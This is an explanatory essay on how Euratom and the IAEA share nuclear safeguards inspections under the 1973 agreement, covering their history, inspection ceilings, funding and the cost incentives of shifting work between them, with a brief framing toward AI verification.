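# How Euratom and the IAEA share the work and cost of nuclear inspections, and what this implies for AI verification

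## Why European nuclear plants have two inspectorates

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks, inspections, seals and cameras that verify that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Most countries receive inspectors from one international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. In 2024, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). The European Union also has a second inspectorate, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), staffed by European Commission employees. A fuel factory in Germany or Spain keeps one set of accounts and admits inspectors from both bodies.

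Euratom and the IAEA were set up at almost the same time and were accountable to different parties. Each pays its own costs, so the total depends on how they divide the work. AI verification raises the same question of how to divide the work, because national, regional and international bodies may all want to examine the same developers.

### What an inspector checks

Inspections start from records that the plant operator keeps. Under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), the current rulebook, the European Commission divides each plant into "material balance areas", zones for which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. Operators normally report every change in stock monthly, within 15 days of the month's end. They also take a physical inventory, counting or measuring everything on hand, once every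 calendar year and no more than 14 months after the previous one.

That count should match the books, which show the last physical inventory plus whatever has come in since, minus whatever has gone out. Suppose a fuel factory counted 10,000 kg of uranium last year and has since received 3,000 kg and shipped 2,800 kg. Its books show 10,200 kg. If the new count finds 10,195 kg, the missing 5 kg is "material unaccounted for". Errors in weighing and chemical analysis, or powder stuck in pipes, can cause such a gap without any theft, so a plant that handles loose material has to test whether the gap fits within its known uncertainties. Fuel at a power reactor is easier to account for because it comes in numbered assemblies that somebody can count.

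Inspectors then compare the operator's reports with the plant's own records, verify where the material is and what it consists of, and look into the causes of any difference. They do this mainly at the yearly physical inventory, but if they came only then, material that disappeared the week after a count could go unnoticed for more than a year. So they also make interim inspections to check recent movements and look for signs of a loss while there is still time to act on it. They inspect plutonium and highly enriched uranium most often, because a weapon-maker could use these soonest.

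Seals and cameras cover the time when no inspector is present. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again, and a camera over a storage pond can show whether anyone moved fuel between visits. Operators must also report without delay if an unexpected change to a container or barrier would let someone remove material.

Euratom plans most of its inspections and notifies the operator in advance. It made 82 visits unannounced or at 48 hours' notice or less in 2020, and 62 in 2021. Both kinds of inspection check what the operator has declared. They are much weaker at finding undeclared plants, a gap that the IAEA's later additional protocol addresses.

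### American fuel and German reactors

Euratom's founders wanted a nuclear industry and needed to accept inspections to get one. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957, during a general energy shortage. The United States, then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only if it stayed traceable and in civilian use. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, recounts in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that safeguards were also a way to keep Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

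These motives were hard to reconcile. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) traces the bargaining through American and British archives. The negotiators took the idea of inspections at any time and in any place from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for an international atomic authority, partly to convince Washington that the system was strict. In January 1956 the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, gave up France's claim to a nuclear weapon, partly for fear of a German bomb, but the renunciation did not last. France then favoured safeguards in its neighbours' plants while resisting them in its own. The Dutch objected that a military programme outside Euratom would defeat the purpose of control, but the other governments needed France in the treaty and gave way.

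Article 77 of the treaty reflects that compromise. It obliges the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert material from the uses they have declared. A state that may lawfully have weapons can therefore declare a military use and still comply.

### Cole's fight against self-inspection

The United States now had to decide how far to trust the new system. In 1958 it was negotiating a joint programme with Euratom to install a million kilowatts of American-type reactors in Europe by 1963. American policy required outside control over nuclear exports, but Euratom wanted the United States to accept Euratom's own inspections instead, partly to keep commercial secrets from the Americans.

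In May 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, arguing that the United States should accept Euratom's own inspections (*Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*). Two months of talks had persuaded him that Euratom would otherwise break off negotiations. He said the new Community needed equal status, so it could not accept outside inspection until the major powers did. Using IAEA inspectors instead would not solve the problem. The Europeans pointed out that the agency's teams would include people from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Dulles thought it politically impossible for America's main continental allies to let them in.

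Sterling Cole, a former US congressman and the IAEA's first director general, fought the deal. The IAEA was meant to control all fissionable material eventually, but its most powerful member was helping a whole region opt out. Cole complained that the United States was sorting countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. He also expected other regions to copy Euratom, for instance with a "Latinatom". American officials also feared that Japan would ask for the same terms. According to Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, Euratom's right of "self-inspection" burdened the agency for many years.

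He got some concessions, which James Lay reported to the US National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Euratom agreed to consult the IAEA so that their systems would be reasonably compatible, and gave it first option on surplus nuclear material from reactors running on American fuel. Euratom also agreed to discuss an IAEA takeover of safeguards on the joint programme once the agency had a working system. Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, calls the wording added to the agreement "hortatory", which seems right, since Euratom had promised to consult and discuss.

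What happened next supported Cole's view more than that of Dulles, who had counted on American rights to check that Euratom's system worked. According to Ozga, Euratom never opened the talks on an IAEA takeover. It steered American reviewers towards its headquarters, kept inspection reports from them, and refused visits at which they could have checked the material on hand against the records. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were. The safeguards may have been good, but if Euratom's closest partner could not tell, neither could the Soviet Union, and Euratom's secrecy about inspections fed Soviet suspicions.

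### The treaty that let both in

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement with the agency. So Euratom's members without nuclear weapons could not keep excluding the IAEA if they joined the treaty.

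They could, however, negotiate as a bloc, because Article III.4 lets states conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The Community's members had asked for this option to preserve their own inspection system. They used it in the 1973 agreement between Euratom, its non-nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA. That agreement took effect in February 1977 and commits the parties to avoid unnecessary duplication.

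European plants have two sets of inspectors because that clause neither exempted regional groups nor required each state to sign alone. An exemption would have left Euratom inspecting itself, and requiring states to sign alone would have made it hard to justify keeping Euratom's inspectors at all.

### Different powers, different audiences

Euratom law applies directly to companies in the member states, so operators must send their reports to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene. The Commission must also approve the techniques that a plant uses to reprocess irradiated fuel. Before an inspector's first assignment in a country, the Commission consults the government, and that consultation covers all of that inspector's later visits. The inspector then has access at all times to the places, data and people that the job requires. If anyone opposes an inspection, the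 Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President must decide within three days.

The Commission can also impose sanctions, which rise from a warning, through the loss of special benefits, to placing a plant under outside administration and finally withdrawing its nuclear material. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, lists eight cases. Seven ended in warnings, the last to the British plant at Sellafield in 2006. In the other case, the Commission placed ANF, a German fuel company, under administration in 1990, and ANF challenged the decision in court. The list alone doesn't show whether there were so few cases in several decades because operators obey the rules or because the Commission prefers persuasion.

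The IAEA works through agreements with states (in this case with the Community as well) and has no such power over companies. The states and the Community must both consent to the inspectors it sends. If the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its director general reports to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency. The Board can call for urgent action and report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off assistance, and the agency can suspend a state's membership privileges. Disputes over what a safeguards agreement means go to an arbitration panel of three or five members rather than a court, and nobody has ever brought a case to such a panel.

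Mildenstein counts the IAEA's lack of a court as a major weakness and judges its system less effective in that respect. She works for the Commission, but her point about enforcement is hard to dispute. The IAEA, however, has more credibility with governments outside the EU. When Euratom finds that all of Germany's plutonium is accounted for, the finding comes from an institution that Germany helps to run. A government in Moscow or Tokyo has more reason to accept the same finding from the IAEA, which answers to a much wider membership. Merging the two has never been as simple as it looks, because neither body's strength makes up for the other's weakness.

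The two inspectorates also differ in what they cover. Euratom's accounting begins with ore at the mine, whereas IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply only after processing has turned the ore into nuclear material. The larger difference is in France, where Euratom's rules cover all civil nuclear material. As a nuclear-weapon state, France has no duty under the treaty to accept IAEA safeguards, though it has voluntarily accepted them for certain civil installations under an agreement in force since 1981.

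Euratom inspections do not cover defence, and France and the Commission long disagreed about where defence begins. The Euratom treaty exempts material that is being "specially processed" for military needs or that sits in a military establishment. The Commission read this narrowly and asked to inspect every French plant except those actually making weapons. France replied in 1961 that the exemption covered the whole military fuel cycle, including the plutonium plant at Marcoule and the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and it largely got its way. The present regulation exempts all installations and material assigned to defence. For plants that might serve either civil or military purposes, the Commission and France agree on special procedures.

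### Who is covered now, and what operators must do

The 1973 agreement now covers 26 of the EU's 27 members. Since Britain's departure France is the only one outside it.

The rules for operators changed on 6 July 2025, when Regulation 2025/974 replaced a regulation from 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old rules had been successful but were gradually becoming less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed.

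The biggest practical change probably concerns new plants. A company planning a reactor or another large installation must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options. It must then send basic information about the plant no later than the first application for a construction licence. The aim is "safeguards by design", because making room for a camera costs less during design than after construction. The reactor developer Newcleo has already sent Euratom the design of a small lead-cooled reactor under these rules, according to Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment*.

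The regulation sets lighter requirements for places that hold one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less. This unit weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel at 4% comes to 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90% comes to 810. It takes ten tonnes of natural uranium to make one effective kilogram. A national authority can also group several small holders into a single reporting unit if together they hold no more than one effective kilogram.

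Waste gets closer attention, and operators must give 200 days' notice before processing material they had earlier written off as waste, unless they are only repackaging it or conditioning it further. Operators now submit declarations and reports electronically. New design questionnaires have applied since 16 December 2025, and new formats for accounting reports will apply from 16 October 2028.

Under the regulation, the European Commission reimburses operators for special services that its inspectors request or that a plant's individual safeguards rules provide for, but only under an agreement signed before the work begins, and without any profit. The regulation does not provide for reimbursement of ordinary bookkeeping. Operators send their stock reports to the Commission, which may pass them on to the IAEA. This is less work for operators than filing separate reports with each inspectorate.

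## What the 1973 agreement says about work and expenses

The 1973 agreement has 98 articles and a Protocol of 25 more, and only Article 15 sets out who pays. Most of the main text follows standard terms that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971 for countries joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Protocol is specific to Euratom and contains most of the rules on which inspectorate does what.

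The timing of the talks helped Euratom. Fischer, an IAEA official, explains in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had signed the treaty in 1969 but held back ratification until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. The negotiations took seven rounds, from November 1971 to July 1972. Together with Denmark and Ireland, these countries had more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA therefore had good reason to accommodate Euratom's inspectorate, which had already been at work for more than a decade.

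### Each inspectorate pays for its own work

Under Article 15, as printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), the IAEA, the Community and the states each pay the cost of carrying out their own responsibilities. However, the IAEA reimburses the Community, a state or a company for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific IAEA request, if it agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request.

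The agreement does not define "extraordinary" expenses, but it requires prior consent, which leaves little room for dispute later. An operator who does the work before getting that consent has no claim to reimbursement. Under a similar US rule, *§ 75.46 Expenses*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells plant operators, in the licence or by letter, which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to cover.

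Operators bear some costs themselves, because IAEA inspectors may not run any equipment in a plant or give orders to its staff. To have a container opened or a fuel assembly moved, they have to ask the operator. The agreement provides no payment for ordinary help of this kind, so the operator pays for it unless a government does.

Euratom and the IAEA do not pay each other for routine inspections. The 1973 agreement has no fee or percentage by which either could compensate the other, so they can divide the cost only by dividing the tasks. Suppose that checking a fuel factory's yearly inventory takes four person-days, where a person-day is one inspector with access to the plant on one day. If Euratom does the whole job, it pays for four days and the IAEA pays for none. If both send a full team, each pays for four days and the total doubles to eight. If Euratom supplies three days and the IAEA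 one, each pays for its own days and the total is four.

This gives the IAEA a financial reason to rely on Euratom, whose work it gets for free. An inspectorate that insists on repeating a check also pays for the repeat, although the plant loses time as well. The negotiators could have used the IAEA's standard terms, which require a party that does not belong to the agency to repay the agency's safeguards expenses in full. Every extra IAEA inspection would then have cost the Europeans money, giving them a much stronger reason to limit the number of inspections.

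### Independent measurements without "unnecessary duplication"

Article 3 requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings. The agency's checks must include "independent measurements and observations", so it cannot simply accept Euratom's reports. It must also take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. Article 4 commits the parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities", and Article 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of Euratom's system.

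All of these requirements are hard to satisfy at once. If an IAEA inspector weighs a container that a Euratom inspector weighed an hour earlier, the second weighing is both an independent measurement and a duplicate. Whether the agreement permits it depends on the word "unnecessary", which the agreement never defines, so the text is consistent with arguments on either side. A Commission official could argue that the second weighing adds nothing, because Euratom's scales are accurate and its staff are independent of the operator. An IAEA official could reply that the agency has to verify that Euratom's weighing is accurate.

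The wording leans towards restraint by the IAEA. Under its standard terms for other countries, the IAEA must avoid unnecessary duplication of a state's accounting and control. The equivalent duty in the European agreement covers safeguards activities in general, including inspections. Article 1 of the Protocol gives the aim as avoiding unnecessary duplication of "the Community's safeguards activities". Euratom's inspectors were already in the plants, so avoiding duplication fell mainly to the IAEA.

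How much the IAEA should limit its own inspections depends partly on Euratom's performance. Article 81 lists what the parties must consider when they decide how much to inspect a plant. Some factors are physical, such as whether the material is loose powder or countable items, and how easy it is to reach. Others concern Euratom, including whether its system is independent of the operators, how promptly it sends its reports, whether those reports agree with the IAEA's own checks, and how much material is unaccounted for. Fischer attached particular weight to independence. In his reading, the IAEA is required to take account of how far Euratom's inspectors can check operators impartially. Article 81 gives no weights for these factors, though, and the parties left the calculation to more detailed rules outside the main text.

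Fischer also explained how the IAEA expected to stay independent while doing less than Euratom. A plant operator constantly takes samples of the material flowing through the plant. Euratom requires a certain number of these samples to check the operator's figures, and the IAEA takes duplicates of some of them. By analysing the duplicates, the IAEA tests both the operator and Euratom. Fischer described this as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one.

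Suppose, as an invented example, that Euratom has 100 samples and the IAEA duplicates 20 of them, chosen at random. If 10 of Euratom's 100 results are wrong, and a duplicate always exposes a wrong result, the IAEA has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one result is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. Duplicating a small share of the samples can therefore expose an inspectorate that is careless or dishonest on a large scale, but it will probably miss a single wrong result. It also fails if anyone can predict which samples the IAEA will pick, so Fischer made it a condition that the choice be purely random. He also required that the IAEA be able to verify both the operator's measurements and Euratom's. He was writing before the agreement came into force, so the plan had not yet been tried under it.

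### The yearly ceilings on inspection

The agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out at each plant. A place that holds no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material, and handles no more than that in a year, gets at most one routine inspection annually. For larger places, Article 80 caps routine inspection in man-days (person-days) and man-years of 300 man-days each.

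In the formulas, E is the plant's stock of nuclear material or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. Annual throughput means the amount that would leave the plant in a year if it ran at its nominal capacity.

| Type of plant | Ceiling in person-days a year | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of 300 | Any reactor | 50 |
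| Plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, and never below 450 | 400 kg of plutonium | 600 |
| Any other plant | One third of 300, plus 0.4 × E | 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment | 356 |

For the plutonium plant, each kilogram counts as one effective kilogram, so E is 400. The square root of 400 is 20, and 30 times 20 is 600 days. For the uranium plant, E is the mass multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 400,000 kg × 0.04² gives 640 effective kilograms. Multiplying 640 by 0.4 gives 256 days, and the fixed allowance of 100 days brings the total to 356.

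The plutonium plant has the higher ceiling even though it holds a thousandth as much material by weight. This fits Article 7, under which the agency should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material readily usable in weapons and minimize its checks on everything else.

Because the formula uses a square root, the ceiling allows fewer inspection days per kilogram at larger plutonium plants. A plant with 1,600 kg has four times as much plutonium as the one in the table, but its ceiling is only twice as high, at 1,200 days. Every plant in this group with less than 225 effective kilograms has the minimum ceiling of 450 days (1.5 man-years).

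The ceiling also jumps at 5% enrichment. If the uranium plant in the table made fuel at exactly 5%, its ceiling would be 500 days. Slightly above 5%, the stricter formula would apply and the ceiling would rise to about 950 days, although the material would be almost the same.

These figures are upper limits, and the IAEA should normally stay below them. Article 78 requires the parties to keep the number, intensity and duration of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Even at their most intensive, inspections may go no further than the IAEA needs to track the material flowing through the plant and the stock on hand. If Euratom thinks the agency is concentrating too heavily on particular plants, it can call for consultations. The parties can also change the figures in Article 80 if the IAEA's Board finds the change reasonable.

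The ceilings apply only to routine inspections. If the information from Euratom and from routine inspections is not enough, the IAEA can make additional special inspections after consulting Euratom. Mildenstein reports in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin that governments strongly resisted this power and that the IAEA has rarely used it.

A ceiling in person-days also limits cost only loosely. The IAEA text defines a person-day as at most eight hours, with no minimum, so a one-hour visit by one inspector counts as a full person-day, and a morning visit by two inspectors counts as two. The ceiling does not cover travel, laboratory analysis, staff time spent on accounts at headquarters, or the price of seals and cameras, so an inspectorate could stay far below it and still have large expenses.

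### What the Protocol assigns to Euratom

Much of the work of safeguards is desk work, and the Protocol gives most of it to Euratom. Euratom collects information on each plant's design, using a questionnaire agreed with the IAEA. It also gathers the operators' stock reports, keeps central accounts and analyses the figures. It sends the IAEA a report of changes in stock every month, and lists of what the plants had on hand after physical inventories. Twice a year the IAEA sends Euratom a statement of its own accounts, so that any differences between the two sets are noticed.

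Euratom and the IAEA examine the design information together and use it to decide where to measure material and where to put seals and cameras. They then write a "facility attachment" for each plant, a confidential document that lists the checks to be made there and estimates the person-days each inspectorate will need. Euratom produces the first draft, with its proposed methods and estimates of effort, and the two bodies complete it jointly. Because a first draft usually shapes the final version, this gives Euratom some influence over how the IAEA spends its own money.

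Facility attachments are much easier to change than the agreement. Amending the agreement requires the consent of the IAEA, the Community and every state. The attachments are part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, documents that the IAEA and the Community can revise between themselves. The attachments still have legal force, and Mildenstein argues that they should take precedence over the working papers the inspectorates have drawn up since 1992. She knows of no case in which the two have conflicted.

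### Inspecting at the same time

The Protocol's basic rule is that the IAEA carries out its inspections at the same time as Euratom's. Euratom draws up the general schedule in co-operation with the IAEA, whose inspectors attend only some of Euratom's inspections. To help the IAEA choose which to attend, Euratom tells it in advance the number, types and contents of the items to be inspected. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for the inspections that IAEA inspectors attended and its reports on the others.

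Under Article 14 of the Protocol, IAEA inspectors should work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough for the agency's purposes. However, the Subsidiary Arrangements can list tasks that the IAEA will do itself. Its inspectors may also do more than observe during a visit if they find this essential and urgent, could not have foreseen the need, and could not otherwise achieve the purpose of the inspection. Mildenstein concludes that in routine inspections the IAEA has a right to be present and observe, while the Community keeps general control and sets the schedule.

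Under Article 22, the IAEA's samples also normally come from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's, and the inspectors take both sets together so that the plant has to interrupt its work only once. But a flaw in the shared selection would mislead both inspectorates. The Protocol therefore requires them to agree beforehand on how to select samples at random and how to check the reference standards used to calibrate their instruments. The IAEA can sample separately if this would keep its total effort lower and the two bodies have agreed on it in advance.

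Having IAEA inspectors observe Euratom's inspections spares the plant a second round of measurements and may reduce the equipment the IAEA needs. But under Article 15 the IAEA still pays an observer's salary, travel and lodging, just as it would for an inspector who does the weighing, and a day of observing counts as a full person-day. The Protocol therefore did much to prevent duplicate measurements but still allowed both agencies to send inspectors, and the arrangement worked this way in practice before 1992.

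It is also unclear who decides whether observation is enough. Article 14 applies "whenever the Agency can achieve the purposes" of its inspections by observing, but there is no test for when it can. The disagreement over what counts as "unnecessary" duplication can therefore recur at any inspection.

### Limits that hold only while Euratom does its part

Under Article 13 of the Protocol, the estimates in a facility attachment become the actual maximum for inspections at that plant in normal operation, and this maximum can be far lower than the ceiling in Article 80. In exchange, Euratom must keep sending its reports and carry out the amount of inspection the attachment sets for it. The information about its safeguards system and the plant must also remain valid, and the arrangements for co-ordinating inspections must stay in use.

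For example, the attachment for the uranium plant in the table might allow the IAEA 80 person-days a year and Euratom 150. If a hiring freeze cut Euratom's inspections to 90 days, Euratom would have broken one of the conditions, and the IAEA would have grounds to say that 80 days were no longer enough. It could ask for more, up to the ceiling of 356. The IAEA would have to pay for the extra days itself, because no money passes between the two bodies, so a saving in the Commission's budget could raise the IAEA's expenses.

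The condition still protects the IAEA, which agreed to inspect less because Euratom was inspecting a good deal. Without Article 13, the IAEA would have had to keep its inspections reduced even if Euratom had stopped its own. The condition also gives "due account" a fairly precise practical meaning, because it ties the IAEA's restraint at each plant to specific work by Euratom.

### The Liaison Committee

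Disagreements about these arrangements go to a Liaison Committee of representatives from both bodies, set up under Article 25 of the Protocol. The committee must meet at least once a year to review how the co-ordination is working, including the estimates of inspection effort. It also meets at a lower level to deal with individual plants, for example when a plant expands and its estimate of person-days is out of date. If officials cannot settle a question there, they refer it to the annual meeting.

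If the IAEA believes that Euratom has not met the conditions in Article 13, the committee must meet as soon as possible. It can discuss the problem and propose new estimates, but it cannot impose them, and neither side has a casting vote. If the two sides still disagree, they can go to the IAEA's Board or to the arbitration panel, which has never been used.

The committee still exists, and Mildenstein describes it as the main channel for co-operation between the two bodies. The high-level group meets once a year and the lower-level group more often, with technical working groups to support it. The additional protocol, in force since 2004, requires governments to supply some information themselves, so representatives of the member states became involved too.

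## What each inspectorate costs and who funds it

Euratom and the IAEA don't bill each other for routine inspections. EU countries pay all of Euratom's costs through the EU budget. They also pay a little over a fifth of the IAEA's costs, and the rest comes from its other members, above all the United States, China and Japan. Moving a task from one inspectorate to the other therefore changes which taxpayers pay for it.

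### The IAEA's verification budget

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides nearly all of it among six programmes, which range from cancer care and crop research to reactor safety. Nuclear verification is the largest, at €171.4 million, or 39% of operating spending.

| Use of the verification budget, 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
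| Three divisions, each responsible for safeguards in a group of states | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Computing and communications | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |

The three divisions that deal directly with states get only 40% of the verification budget. At the 2024 rate of just over 3,000 inspections a year, the whole budget comes to about €57,000 per inspection, and the three divisions' share to about €23,000.

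Cancelling one visit would save the agency less than either amount. Salaries and benefits take up 74% of its operating budget and travel only 4%, so a cancelled trip at first saves little more than the cost of travel. The inspector's freed time has value only if the agency has other work for that person or eventually employs fewer people. Estimates that multiply saved inspection days by an average cost per day therefore tend to overstate how much money a government gets back.

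### Four decades of budget restraint

The IAEA grew quickly in the 1970s, when many countries concluded safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some members worried it would become too large. In 1985 the Geneva Group, an informal club of the UN's largest contributors, urged "zero real growth", meaning the budget should rise only as fast as inflation. Governments have made exceptions, for instance after the Chernobyl accident, but the budget has otherwise stayed fairly flat.

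The policy later tightened to "zero nominal growth", under which the agency gets the same number of euros each year however much prices rise. John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, describe the change in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

The 2026–2027 budget is of this stricter kind. The IAEA's secretariat proposed a price adjustment of 3.8% a year, but the member states removed it, cutting €51.0 million from the proposal over two years. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, described the lack of an adjustment for 2027 as another 3.8% reduction. That figure may slightly overstate inflation, because the IAEA's method adds a correction of 1.8 percentage points to the forecast rise in consumer prices. Measured against the forecast alone, the cut is about 2% a year.

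In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated zero-nominal-growth budgets are cuts in real terms and can't continue without affecting the agency's work. It added that safeguards will probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material and the number of plants keep growing. Even so, it accepted the draft 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus".

### Voluntary money and late payments

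The regular budget does not cover everything the IAEA plans to do. For 2026, the agency lists a further €40.2 million of verification work and €11.1 million of capital investment as "unfunded". Together these make up 23% of the programme's full cost of €223.7 million, and the agency has to raise that share from voluntary contributions or leave the work undone.

The United States has long been a major voluntary donor, and China has become a significant one. The EU (2026) points to the safeguards support programmes run by the Commission and member states, and to other donations of money and goods. Some of this help is equipment and research that both inspectorates can use.

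Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can give donors too much influence over what the agency does. This worry seems reasonable, because a government can hold down the regular budget for everyone and then pay separately for the programmes it cares about. Programmes without a rich sponsor have to rely on the regular budget.

Some member states pay even their compulsory contributions late. The EU put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. According to the column in The Korea Times, the United States and China together owe about 45% of the annual budget, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The only penalty for not paying is the loss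 of voting rights, which applies only to members more than two years behind.

The EU supports a larger cash reserve, equal to one twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would be less than a third of the unpaid amount.

Euratom doesn't depend on the United States or China to pay its inspectors, so European plants would still have an inspectorate checking their nuclear material accounts if the IAEA ran short of money. But that would do little to reassure governments outside Europe unless the IAEA could still afford to verify Euratom's findings.

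### How the IAEA divides its bill

A country's IAEA bill depends mainly on its income and hardly at all on how many inspections it receives. The agency expects to recover €1.5 million under safeguards agreements in 2026, less than 1% of what it spends on verification.

The calculation starts from the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) bases each country's percentage on gross national income, with reductions for low income per head and for debt. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%.

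The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) adapts these figures to the agency's slightly different membership. The United States, the largest contributor, pays 25% instead of 22%. The 21 members at the minimum rate stay at 0.001% each. The IAEA then multiplies everyone else's UN percentage by a single coefficient, so that the total comes to exactly 100%:

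(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 ≈ 0.962

The 99.965 is the sum of all IAEA members' UN percentages. Germany, for example, pays 5.692% at the UN, so its basic rate at the IAEA is 5.48%.

The agency applies these rates separately to safeguards and to everything else. The safeguards part for 2026 is €172.4 million, which is the verification budget plus €1 million of capital spending. Germany's share is about €9.4 million and Malta's is about €33,000.

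For safeguards, the IAEA also applies "shielding", a partial discount for many members that it has been phasing out. It still classes 122 members as shielded, but two of the three remaining categories now pay their full basic rate and the third pays 88% of it. Thirty-two unshielded members cover the shortfall.

The UN percentages of the 27 EU countries add up to 22.219%. Multiplying this by the coefficient gives 21.4%, or about €36.9 million of the safeguards bill, though shielding may change the true figure slightly. This total includes France, which is outside the 1973 agreement. Without France, the share is 17.7%.

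At 21.4%, EU countries would have paid about €11 million of the €51 million that the members removed from the two-year budget.

### Euratom's budget

Euratom's costs have no equally simple total. Euratom has no membership dues of its own and draws on the general EU budget, which governments finance mostly through contributions linked to national income. That budget has a line for nuclear safeguards, but the inspectors' salaries are paid from another part of the budget.

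The European Commission's job notice *Euratom Inspector* (2025) offered temporary posts in its energy department in Luxembourg, at the same assistant grades as other Commission staff. The safeguards budget line alone therefore leaves out inspectors' pay. If Euratom's costs resemble the IAEA's, where pay takes up almost three quarters of the operating budget, staff are probably the largest expense.

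Even with salaries added, the two totals would be hard to compare, because a cheaper inspectorate might have less work or easier work. Euratom checks uranium ore and every civil plant in France. The IAEA has to deal with Iran and stays ready to return to North Korea.

### Who gains when work moves

The financial incentives can be worked out without knowing Euratom's total. Suppose a task costs one unit whichever body does it, and IAEA members adjust the agency's budget to its workload. Call the EU's share of that budget *s*.

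If the IAEA hands the task to Euratom, EU countries pay one unit more to Euratom and *s* less to the IAEA. They are worse off by 1 − *s*, and the other IAEA members are better off by the same amount. With *s* at 0.214, the effects for a €100 task are:

| Change | EU countries | Other IAEA members | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA hands the task to Euratom | Pay €78.60 more | Save €78.60 | No change |
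| Euratom hands the task to the IAEA | Save €78.60 | Pay €78.60 more | No change |
| Euratom stops duplicating an IAEA check | Save €100 | No change | Save €100 |
| The IAEA stops duplicating a Euratom check | Save €21.40 | Save €78.60 | Save €100 |

Dropping a duplicate check saves the same amount overall whichever inspectorate drops it, but European finance ministries keep the whole saving when Euratom drops it and only about a fifth when the IAEA does.

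In practice the two bodies won't have identical costs. A Euratom inspector who is already at a plant might do a €100 IAEA task for €60. Handing it over would save €40 overall, but EU countries would pay the €60 and get back only €21.40, a loss of €38.60, while the other members gained €78.60. In general, EU countries save money only if Euratom can do the work for less than *s* times the IAEA's cost, or just over a fifth of it. The members as a whole save money whenever Euratom is cheaper at all, so many sensible transfers would cost EU countries money.

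By the same arithmetic, EU countries can also save money by shifting work to the IAEA, even when the total cost rises. Suppose Euratom gave up a €100 task and the IAEA needed €400 to do it instead. EU countries would pay €85.60 of the IAEA's extra cost and be €14.40 better off. The IAEA's other members would pay €314.40 for work that used to cost them nothing.

These calculations treat the EU as one payer, although its 27 member states pay separately. This probably makes little difference, because contributions to the EU budget and to the IAEA both roughly follow national income. Germany accounts for about a quarter of the EU countries' combined UN percentage. If it also pays about a quarter of the EU budget, a €100 transfer to Euratom costs it around €25 and saves it at most €5.50, which is close to the ratio for the EU as a whole.

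A country with its own national inspectorate has a weaker incentive to take over tasks. If Germany took over a €100 task alone, it would pay the full €100 and save at most €5.50. A regional body spreads the cost across its members, who together get €21.40 back. A larger group would recover more, and a group that included every IAEA member would recover the full €100.

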